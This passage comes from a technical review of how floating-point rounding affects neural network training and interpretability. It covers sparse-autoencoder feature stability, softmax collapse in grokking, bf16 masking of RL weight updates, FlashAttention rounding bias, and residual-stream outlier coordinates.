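The damage to features grows steadily as the rounding gets coarser. Nothing is retrained, so unstable training can't be responsible. Rounding changes the model's activations, so the rounded model is a different reference computation from the one the SAE was trained to describe. At 6 bits, most of the affected features were blurred rather than lost, and in Gemma none had a correlation below 0.5. Strong features survived most often. In Pythia at 6 bits, 96 per cent of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 13 per cent in the bottom quarter.

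Duan emphasises that ordinary performance tests can miss these changes. Rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity by about 6 per cent, while 18.7 per cent of its features fell below the threshold. The improvement is doubtful because the unrounded model's perplexity was 459 in one test and 46 in the other, both surprisingly high for Gemma-2-2B. But the feature measurements don't depend on the perplexity figures, and many features of a full-precision SAE are likely to behave differently when it is applied to a 6-bit model.

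### When one direction dominates the data

Some of the worst disagreement between seeds comes from *massive activations*, the few very large activations that make the first principal component (PC1) dominate the variance in many models. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of TopK SAEs by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

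This happens because a TopK SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Suppose an activation is 10 units long and lies exactly along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 can reproduce it with an activation of 10. So can two features tilted 60 degrees to either side, each with an activation of 10. Each contributes 5 units along PC1, and their sideways parts, 8.7 units each, cancel. Another run may tilt its pair into a different dimension. Both runs then reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the cosine between their features is only 0.25, below the 0.7 that counts as a match.

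Such features look important because removing one of a pair leaves the other's component perpendicular to PC1 uncancelled. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the perpendicular component of each top feature, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature.

TopK limits the number of active features but not their size, so it does not favour the single aligned feature over the tilted pair. An L1 penalty does, because the tilted pair has a total activation of 20 and the aligned feature only 10. Adding a small L1 penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across runs from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1 per cent. The penalty did not replace the tilted features with a single aligned one. Partly aligned features still made up 73 per cent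 of the top 50, but most of them now recurred across runs.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to *bypass* PC1. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the SAE's output. In the models where the top features had been less reproducible than average, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For an existing SAE, excluding features partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking worked about as well. The bypass also made the top-ranked features more useful for switching Pythia-1.4B's choice between "is" and "are", raising the success rate from zero to 37.5 per cent.

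This problem comes from scaling rather than rounding, because the tilted pair is a perfect solution in exact arithmetic and extra digits would not rule it out. When Delisle and Tan recomputed a gradient-based ranking for GPT-2 in float32, the top 50 features stayed the same. Scale also distorts the usual measure of quality. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Rounding may still affect which pair a particular run finds, as any small disturbance can.

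The bypass mostly increases recurrence among the top-ranked features. Across all features, between 44 and 68 per cent recurred with the bypass, about the same as without it, so massive activations don't explain most seed dependence.

### Whether unstable features belong to the model

A feature that fails to reappear may still be real. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the 20 features in the plane were real by construction, but the SAEs did not find them consistently.

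A clear meaning does not show that a feature is genuine either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the SAEs' features reappeared across seeds, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

A feature's reappearance across seeds is better evidence, but it may only show what SAE training finds easily. Yeung could use how often and how strongly features were active to predict fairly well which ones would recur. Even when features from two seeds correlated above 0.9, removing them had closely similar effects on GPT-2's predictions in only about 59 per cent of cases. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on artificial data, three of four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. On real language models, baselines with frozen random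 parts matched fully trained SAEs on standard tests.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. Yeung concludes that counting agreements between retrained SAEs cannot show whether their features are the ones the model uses.

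## Rounding errors that shape the trained network

Rounding errors during training can leave genuine structure in a network's weights, and analyzing the network in float64 afterward will not remove it. The best-studied case comes from rounding errors in computing the loss from the logits.

### When the gradient of a correct answer rounds to zero

A classifier's loss on one example is −log(q), where q is the probability it gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − q. If there are two classes with logits 0 and 16, and the second is correct, the true gradient has size 1.13 × 10⁻⁷, and a standard log-softmax in float32 gives 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. With logits 0 and 17, the true size is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the same function gives exactly zero.

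The cause is absorption. After subtracting the largest logit, the software adds up the exponentials. The correct class contributes exactly 1 and the other class contributes e⁻ᵐ, where m is the *margin* between the two logits. In a format with p significand bits, adding anything up to 2⁻ᵖ to 1 leaves it unchanged. The sum is therefore exactly 1 once e⁻ᵐ ≤ 2⁻ᵖ, or m ≥ p ln 2. This threshold is 5.5 in bf16 (8 bits), 16.6 in float32 (24 bits) and 36.7 in float64 (53 bits). Some papers use (p − 1) ln 2 instead, which gives 15.9 for float32. This is slightly too low for rounding to nearest, since the gradient in the first example is not zero at a margin of 16.

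With more than two classes, the margin is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. If 112 wrong classes all have the same logit, the correct logit must exceed each of them by about 21.4 to reach the float32 threshold, provided the software adds the small exponentials together before adding the 1.

Prieto and colleagues named this failure *softmax collapse*. It affects only the gradient for the correct class. Floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero than near 1, so the gradient for the wrong class is still accurate at 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits sum to zero. After collapse they no longer do, because the wrong logits are still pushed down slightly but nothing pushes the correct logit up.

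### Grokking and slingshots

Networks rarely reach such margins during training, but small ones learning modular addition often do. They quickly memorise the training examples and, much later, suddenly start getting unseen examples right too. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*, and it is now a popular way to study how circuits form. Before the jump, the network already gets every training example right, so it can lower its loss just by becoming more confident, and the margins keep growing.

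In 2022, Vimal Thilak and colleagues reported that the loss in such runs stayed near zero for long periods, then spiked, and that test accuracy often jumped at the same time. They named this pattern the *slingshot mechanism* and related it to the way the optimiser crosses the edge of stability. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reverse-engineered a network trained on modular addition, instead attributed the spikes in his runs to computing log-softmax in float32, and switched to float64 for that calculation.

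One reader objected that the error, the difference between a gradient of 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ and a gradient of zero, was far too small to matter. The networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size plus a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default.

Adam's division is the reason it can. With a steady gradient g, Adam moves the weight by the learning rate times g/(g + 10⁻⁸). For g = 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, that is 80 per cent of a full step, and for g = 0 it is no step at all. The objection would be sound if the constant were 10⁻⁵, because the same gradient would then produce only 0.4 per cent of a full step. (The gradients of weights differ in size from those of logits, so these percentages are only a guide.)

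### Collapse stops generalisation

Prieto and colleagues showed that softmax collapse can prevent grokking. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without *weight decay*, a steady shrinking of the weights that usually accompanies grokking, and counted how many examples had collapsed. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened earlier with a float32 softmax than with a float64 one, and earlier still with fp16. When they deliberately set the correct class's gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

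"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" traces the growing margins to *naïve loss minimisation*. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its logits. Changing the logits (0, 5) to (0, 10), for example, cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005 without changing the prediction. Most of the gradient soon points in the direction that scales up the logits.

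The simplest remedy is to compute the softmax in float64, but this only postpones collapse. Networks trained on 40 per cent of the possible pairs still collapsed before they could generalise. Prieto and colleagues also proposed StableMax, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. The logits (0, 17) then give the correct class a probability of 18/19, or 0.95, which is far from the threshold. With StableMax, networks grokked on 40 per cent of the pairs without weight decay. But StableMax also changes the loss in exact arithmetic, so its success does not by itself show that rounding was the obstacle. Their third remedy, an optimiser called ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only scales the logits, and networks trained with it generalised without the usual delay.

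### How collapse causes the spikes

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced the slingshots themselves to softmax collapse. Each class's logit is the dot product of the final activation vector and that class's row of weights. In exact arithmetic, the updates to the rows cancel across classes, so the average row stays the same. After collapse, the updates no longer cancel, and the average row moves opposite to the average activation vector. This pushes the activations further from the average row, and the two changes reinforce each other, so both grow exponentially. The team calls this *numerical feature inflation*. It adds roughly the same amount to every logit of an example, which does not affect the probabilities, so the loss does little to stop it.

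Some examples move faster than others, and eventually a few margins fall back below the threshold and their gradients suddenly reappear. By then, Adam's running measure of gradient size has become tiny, so the optimiser takes an enormous step and the loss returns to the level of random guessing.

Liu and colleagues tested each link in this chain separately.

| Change to the training run | Result |
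|---|---|
| Compute only the loss in float64 | No spikes |
| Subtract the mean from the logit gradients, so they sum to zero | No spikes |
| Subtract the average activation vector before the last layer (batch normalization) | No spikes |
| Normalize each activation vector separately before the last layer | Spikes begin earlier |
| Raise Adam's constant to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer spikes |
| Raise Adam's constant to 10⁻⁵ | No spikes |
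| Switch to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once the loss reaches zero | A spike at about the same time, then permanent divergence |

The intervention in the second row is the most specific, because it keeps the calculation in float32 and corrects only the imbalance. The last three rows show why small gradients matter. Adam magnifies them, and limiting the magnification removes the spikes. Gradient descent with an equally large step size also spikes, so the trigger does not depend on how Adam adapts.

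The team also estimated the size of the step at a spike. If a gradient that has stayed around 3 × 10⁻⁹ jumps to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, Adam's formula gives a step of about 0.0004, which matches the steps they saw. The estimate fits less well before the spike, where a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would give steps of 0.00023, over twenty times the 0.00001 they measured. Most weights probably had much smaller gradients, or gradients that kept changing sign. The interventions in the table are better evidence than this calculation.

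Rounding had the opposite effect in a language model. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter GPT and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, often in stock phrases such as "example.org". Computing the loss in float64 instead of float32 made the logits grow more, with a mean of 498 rather than 183 after 100,000 steps. The team thinks that very frequent tokens pull the average row and the activations in the same direction, while collapse pushes them apart and so limits the growth. A large offset shared by all the logits also made Pythia-70M fragile in bf16, and this result suggests that a more precise loss would not necessarily have prevented it.

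### A loss function without the threshold

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) ran a cleaner test in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* by removing the rounding error without changing the loss. Standard software computes the correct class's gradient at margin m as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1. This is algebraically equal to −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), but the second form stays accurate until e⁻ᵐ underflows, at a margin of about 88 in float32. Any difference between training runs with the two forms must therefore come from rounding.

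They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and varied the format of the loss calculation.

| Format of the loss | Threshold | Test accuracy, standard | Final margin, standard | Test accuracy, fixed | Final margin, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 5.5 | 93.3% | 5.1 | 100% | 17.9 |
| float32 | 16.6 | 94.3% | 13.0 | 100% | 17.9 |
| float64 | 36.7 | 100% | 17.9 | 100% | 17.9 |

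Accuracy with the standard loss varied by 5 to 7 points between seeds, so the margins are the clearer result. With the fix, the margins ended at 17.9 in all three formats. Barron and colleagues explain that weight decay balances Adam's steps at this point. The steps shrink once the gradients, which are proportional to e⁻ᵐ for a margin m, fall to about the size of Adam's constant. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, this happens at a margin of about ln(10⁸), or 18.4.

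The default constant therefore lets the margin pass the float32 threshold of 16.6 before leveling off. A constant of 10⁻⁷ would stop it at 16.1, just short of the threshold. By the same reasoning, a constant of 10⁻¹⁶ should cause trouble even in float64, since the margin would level off at 36.8, just above the threshold of 36.7. In a test with that constant, the standard float64 loss ended with a margin of 30.1, while the fixed loss reached 36.8.

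The earlier remedies worked less well. Making the gradients sum to zero gave 97.9 per cent accuracy with the default constant but only 48.9 per cent with a constant of 10⁻¹². Accuracy fell because this method restores only a small part of the correct class's gradient. StableMax gave 97.3 per cent with the default constant, and its margins grew into the thousands.

Slingshots often coincide with better test accuracy, but Barron and colleagues found that whether they help depends on the set-up. In networks with layer normalization and no weight decay, each spike enlarges the weights, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Without layer normalization or weight decay, a spike can be destructive. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, runs with the standard and fixed losses gave the same results up to 61 per cent test accuracy. A spike then cut the standard run's accuracy to 23 per cent,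 while the fixed run continued to 85 per cent. Anyone comparing the circuits in two such networks would be comparing different stages of learning because of a few digits in the loss. Counting the training examples whose loss is exactly zero is an easy way to check for this problem.

Barron and colleagues also fixed a cancellation error. When a student network learns to copy a teacher's probabilities, the gradient is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so it should be zero if the networks are identical. Standard software computes the two sets by slightly different steps, which left a gradient of about 10⁻³ in bf16 and 10⁻⁸ in float32. In bf16, Adam magnified this gradient enough to drive an identical student away from its teacher and lower its accuracy. Edge attribution with KL divergence can go wrong in the same way at the clean run.

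### A robustness that came from rounding

Softmax collapse has also misled researchers about what networks learn. In 2024, Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues reported that networks trained far beyond memorisation become robust to *adversarial attacks*, tiny changes to an input designed to cause a wrong answer. They described this as another form of grokking. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog reproduced the effect in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) and found two different causes.

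The attack finds harmful changes to the input by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. After collapse, that gradient carries little useful information, so the attack fails. When Van den Beemt and colleagues rescaled the logits before attacking, an image classifier that had seemed robust lost nearly all its accuracy, which showed that its robustness was an artifact of the analysis. Training the classifier in float64 only delayed the effect, because its logits grew large enough to collapse in that format too.

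Rounding during training had also internally changed smaller networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. In float32, their loss became unstable, many neurons stopped responding to any training image, and the networks kept a little robustness even against the improved attack. In float64, the loss stayed stable and the delayed robustness never appeared. Rounding during the attack made the change in the float32 networks look much larger than it was. With a squared-error loss, which has no softmax, Adam's oversized steps caused a similar effect.

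### Updates too small for bf16

Rounding can also hide changes that training has made. Developers often finish a language model with *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model generates answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after RL and reported that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. They concluded that RL updates a small subnetwork. If so, interpretability researchers could look for the cause of a new behaviour among a small share of the weights.

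However, these models were in bf16. Near 0.02, bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight there has to move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. RL often uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so the weight would need about 60 full steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

If training keeps the weights only in bf16, these small updates are lost for good. Most training software instead keeps a float32 *master copy*, in which small updates add up, and rounds it to bf16 whenever the model generates text. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that even with a float32 master copy, over 99.4 per cent of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. *AuroraRL* (2026) reported that in Qwen3-8B,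 only 1.27 per cent of the weights that changed in float32 during a step also changed in bf16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of RL and concluded that the sparsity of the weight changes arises in the conversion to bf16, not in the float32 update.

### What a bf16-aware comparison finds

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 numbers are closer together than that, so a weight can move to a different stored value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, a change of 128 bf16 steps that the test misses.

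They add that a fixed tolerance can also err the other way, by treating 1,024.001 and 1,024.002 as different when bf16 would store them as the same number. That can't happen when both models are in bf16, as these were, so here the tolerance can only exaggerate the sparsity. In the appendix to Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ reduces the unchanged share from 81 to 52 per cent in one model and from 96 to 72 per cent in another, but only from 68.5 to 68.1 per cent in a third. At that tolerance, the share ranges from 50 to 88 per cent across the twelve models listed.

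Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training matched within a relative tolerance of one part in a thousand. Neighbouring bf16 numbers always differ by more than that, so only identical values counted as a match. RL left between 36 and 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6 and 18.8 per cent. The lowest RL figures, 36 and 38 per cent, came from two versions of a model with an unusually long RL run of over 3,000 steps, which gave small updates more time to add up.

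Much sparsity therefore remains in the stored weights, but this does not mean that RL produced no updates for the unchanged ones. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough to lift small updates above the rounding threshold, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also report that when Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) stored the weights in float32 in *RL's Razor*, most of the sparsity disappeared, although the model performed no better. The "subnetwork" seems to consist largely of the weights that moved far enough to cross a rounding boundary.

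To further support their case for the subnetwork, Mukherjee and colleagues retrained models with every weight outside it frozen. These models performed as well as fully trained ones or better, which is evidence that those runs did not need to update the frozen weights. All the weights also matched those from full training to within 10⁻⁴, but this is weaker evidence because, at the peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight would need about 200 full steps in one direction to move that far. Mukherjee and colleagues also suggested that sparse updates might explain why RL preserves a model's earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this and found that sparsity did not consistently predict forgetting. The KL divergence between the new and old models' outputs on the new task predicted it much better.

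### Whether the hidden updates matter

The updates that bf16 rounding hides can have a large combined effect. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) took a single RL step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and tested the model on 64 logic puzzles. The float32 version's accuracy rose from 17 to 84 per cent. The bf16 version stayed at 19 per cent over three steps because almost none of its stored weights had changed. In their longer runs, the bf16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy.

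The two copies can become quite different models. Gao and Gao found that the saved float32 master sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below the bf16 copy made from it. Training had used the bf16 copy to generate answers and compute gradients, and had never run the master. A researcher studying such a model has to decide which copy is the reference computation. Choosing float32 because it is more precise could mean explaining a model that was not the one run during training.

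One remedy is to round at random. A weight a quarter of the way from one bf16 number up to the next rounds up a quarter of the time, so the average is correct and no update is systematically lost. Random rounding, combined with computing the loss on the rounded copy, beat ordinary rounding by more than one point in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs and lost in one.

Rounding only partly explains where RL changes a model. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between runs (the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either) was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows and columns. The team attributes this to the geometry of the pretrained model, which they say steers RL away from the weights that matter most to its main singular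 directions. To test this, they rotated some layers' weights without changing the model's function, and the overlap fell to chance in those layers only.

That test does not fully separate geometry from rounding. Small weights have finer bf16 steps, so the same update is more likely to change their stored values, and two runs from the same model share the same small weights. Rotating a layer also changes which weights are small, so it would reduce the overlap even if rounding were the only cause. A chance level that accounted for each weight's size would be a fairer comparison, and comparing the float32 master copies would be better still.

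### Biased rounding in FlashAttention

Rounding errors do the most lasting damage when they all point the same way. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated a failure that users had reported for more than two years. GPT-2 would train normally for several thousand steps in bf16 with FlashAttention, a fused implementation of attention, before its loss suddenly exploded. To rule out chance differences in the data, they reused the batches from a failed run in the same order.

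They narrowed down the cause by changing one thing at a time. Training still failed when they processed the whole sequence at once instead of in FlashAttention's usual blocks. Using FlashAttention in the second layer alone was enough to cause the failure, and replacing it in that layer alone prevented it. The problem in that layer was the attention output, which the software rounded to bf16 and then reused to compute gradients. Computing only that output in float32 kept training stable, even when they did so for just six of the twelve heads.

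The error in a head's query weights is a sum over tokens, where each term is the token's rounding error times a matrix. Qiu and Yao found that the matrices were very similar across tokens and training steps, and that the rounding errors were positive on balance. Over 1,000 steps, errors with random signs would typically add up to about 32 times the size of one error, while errors with the same sign would add up to 1,000 times. The weights therefore grew steadily in one direction until training failed. A small change to FlashAttention that removed the rounding bias prevented the failure.

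Before the loss explodes, a model like this can seem to be training normally while one head's query matrix contains a growing direction caused by rounding. An SVD in float64 would confirm that the direction exists, and a researcher using a Marchenko–Pastur threshold might well count it as learned. To find out where it came from, the researcher would have to retrain on the same batches with the attention output in float32, as Qiu and Yao did.

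## Outlier coordinates, a rounding explanation that failed

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than the rest, and they are mostly the same coordinates whatever the text. Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run language models in 8 bits, called them "emergent outliers". *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports strong evidence against rounding as the cause, though it had seemed plausible.

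The outliers are surprising because the architecture gives almost no reason to favour one coordinate over another. Each layer reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose we rotate the stream with an orthogonal matrix R, so that x becomes Rx, and replace every reading matrix W with WRᵀ. A layer then computes (WRᵀ)(Rx), which equals Wx. If we also multiply the writing matrices by R, the model computes the same function with different coordinates. Features should therefore point in arbitrary directions. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 1 would typically contribute 1/√1,280, or about 0.03, to each. A network that does favour particular axes has a *privileged basis*.

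### Why rounding might favour separate coordinates

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that finite precision makes it useful for a network to put features of different sizes in different coordinates. Suppose a large feature has length 1,000 and a small one adds 0.05 to each of 1,280 coordinates. If the large feature lies along one coordinate, the other 1,279 hold values near 1, where bf16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so the small feature survives in them. If the large feature is spread evenly, every coordinate holds about 28, where bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Adding 0.05 then changes nothing, and the small feature is lost to absorption.

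If this account is right, the outliers work through rounding and would have no purpose in exact arithmetic. Moving a model to other axes should then make its predictions worse. The outliers should also appear in the coordinates in which the model adds up the residual stream, because absorption happens there.

### Kurtosis as a measure

Elhage and colleagues used a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual stream coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose values sometimes went beyond ±6. To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. They computed it across the coordinates of each token's activation vector, then averaged over many tokens.

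The neutral value of kurtosis is 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. One way to generate a random direction is to draw each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescale the vector. If every feature has a random direction, an activation vector is a weighted sum of such vectors, so its coordinates are also normally distributed. Making one of 1,280 coordinates 20 times its typical size raises the kurtosis to about 74.

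The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When the team applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3, as the argument implies. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that a network has no privileged basis, because features aligned with the coordinates could happen to have normally distributed values.

### Rotating the model

Layer normalization's small coordinate dependence isn't needed to produce the outliers. It was an obvious possible cause, since layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalization with a version of RMSNorm that divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies it by a single learned number. The new model performed just as well, and its outliers were as extreme as before or slightly more so.

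The replacement also made the model's function exactly independent of the residual stream's axes, so the team could rotate a trained model's weights as described above, and any change in its predictions had to come from rounding. Random rotations raised the loss on average, but by much less than changing the random seed did. The increase was tiny compared with the model's loss of 3.02 nats, so the trained model did not need its large features to be in separate coordinates.

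Rounding could still have mattered during training. Gradients also vary over many orders of magnitude, and rounding them might have pushed features into separate coordinates even if the finished model no longer benefited. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the *shared rotation* model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read the stream and reversed it when it wrote, so the stream and the layers' weights had different axes. In the *independent rotations* model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models' final loss matched the baseline's to within noise.

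| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream's axes | Kurtosis in the layers' axes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3, much like the baseline |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The strongest evidence against the rounding explanation comes from the shared rotation model, which adds large and small features together in the stream's axes but developed outliers in the axes of the weights. The independent rotations model suggests that each layer has only a slight preference for its own coordinates, and that large outliers develop when many layers share the same coordinates.

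Elhage and colleagues call the case against rounding strong but not "completely airtight". One gap is that rounding can also occur in the layers' axes, when the rotated vector enters a matrix multiplication. However, if that rounding made aligned features valuable, the model with independent rotations should have performed worse.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Elhage and colleagues ruled out the other candidates and suspected that Adam was the cause, because it scales each weight's step separately. Suppose two weights have the gradient (1, 0.1). On its first step, Adam moves both by the learning rate, in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.78, −0.64) and Adam steps in the direction (1, −1). In the original axes, that step changes only the first weight. Gradient descent would take the same step in either set of axes.

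Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured this effect inside attention heads. A head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together leaves the function unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations, along with *noise twins* that differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. With Adam, the rotated pair separated at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as the noise twins. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56 per cent. Pairs trained with gradient descent, or with a form of Adam that uses one scale for all weights, stayed about as close as the noise twins.

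Singh's experiment shows that Adam responds to coordinates, but not that it causes outliers. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested that in 2024 by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The model's *excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent and momentum. Gradient descent with momentum took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison was practical only because the model was so small.

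In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separated the axes Adam uses from the axes in which the computer stores the model. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient, runs Adam in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. The model keeps its ordinary coordinates, so any benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates would remain. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and also varied the softmax and the normalization layer. The modified softmax lets an attention head give almost no attention to any token, and the modified normalization layer has one learned scale instead of one per coordinate.

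| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalization scales | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Modified | One | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Modified | One | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent | Modified | One | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard | One | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

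The gradient descent runs were eight times longer than the others. With both architectural changes in place, rotating Adam's axes removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. This is further evidence against the rounding hypothesis.

### Why Adam is not the only cause

The last two rows of the table show that large outliers can survive when Adam's axes are random. With the standard softmax, most of the remaining outliers are at the first token, where attention sinks and massive activations form. In a longer run of the same model size, OrthoAdam alone reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 at the other tokens, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token.

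Larger models show the same dependence on architecture. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with Muon, an optimiser that sets all the singular values of each update to about 1 and so has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with Muon when Adam still trained the embeddings, and 361 when Muon trained the embeddings too. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with single-scale normalization and a learned matrix that mixes the embedding coordinates.

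Outliers can also shrink greatly in models still trained with Adam. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, measured kurtosis on a scale where 1 means that all coordinates are equally large. A 125-million-parameter model trained with Adam had a kurtosis of 61.4. Removing the usual normalization layers while keeping Adam reduced it to 12.0. Switching to SOAP, which runs Adam in axes learned from the gradients, reduced it to 5.1 with those layers and 1.2 without them.

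These results change what we can conclude from the original LayerNorm experiment. If Adam and per-coordinate scales can each produce outliers, the outliers may remain after one of them is removed, even if it contributed to them. The shared rotation experiment is less open to this objection. It moved the weights to other axes but still rounded the stream's sums in the stream's axes, and no outliers appeared where only the rounding remained.

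Researchers do not yet fully understand how Adam produces the outliers. He et al. offer a partial explanation, showing that when the activation vectors for different inputs are very similar, either a few coordinates must be very large or many coordinates must be strongly related to one another. Rotation can turn one pattern into the other. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the largest outliers also had the most similar inputs. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam favours a few large coordinates, while SOAP spreads the same variation across many.

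### Whether the outliers do anything

An outlier can serve a purpose even if its alignment with a coordinate is a side effect of training. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use outliers to rescale everything else. One very large coordinate shrinks all the others through RMSNorm, much as GPT-2's entropy neurons do. In one of their models, the learned scale for the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004, while most scales stayed near 1, so the normalization layer shrinks the other coordinates and then almost erases the outlier itself.

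Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models with a cap on activations. Training diverged with a cap of 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. They then added a learned gate after each normalization layer, which gave a model another way to rescale. Its largest activation was 430, compared with 2,800 in an otherwise similar model, and its loss was 1.951, compared with 1.957.

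*S2D* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and calls the extreme magnitudes "predominantly optimization artifacts". Part of its evidence is that rotation can remove outliers without hurting performance. But rotation preserves a vector's length, so the large component is still there, spread over many coordinates, and affects RMSNorm exactly as before. Rotation therefore tests whether the axis matters but not whether the size does, which can be tested by capping the activations.

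The models of Kaul and colleagues and of Park and colleagues are better evidence that a good language model does not need outliers. A model trained in the usual way may still depend on its outliers, so a researcher explaining that model should treat them as genuine.

### What a rotation can test

Rotation changes the rounding errors but leaves the function unchanged in exact arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues could therefore test the hypothesis without running the model at higher precision. If the model had benefited from rounding, rotation would have reduced its performance.

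The test needs an architecture whose function does not depend on the axes. In a trained model with RMSNorm, a researcher can usually arrange this by merging the norm's per-coordinate scales into the weight matrices that follow. This does not work for the neurons inside a layer, because the activation function acts on each one separately.

The result also applies only to the number format tested. Park and colleagues rounded an Adam-trained model to 4 bits and got a perplexity of 14,476. QuaRot, which rotates activations before rounding, lowered it to 16.6. As in Yeung's 4-bit test, a single outlier makes the rounding steps coarse for every value that shares its scale. Floating-point numbers each have their own exponent, so Nanda and Silverstein could instead expect that concentrating a large feature in one coordinate would protect the others.

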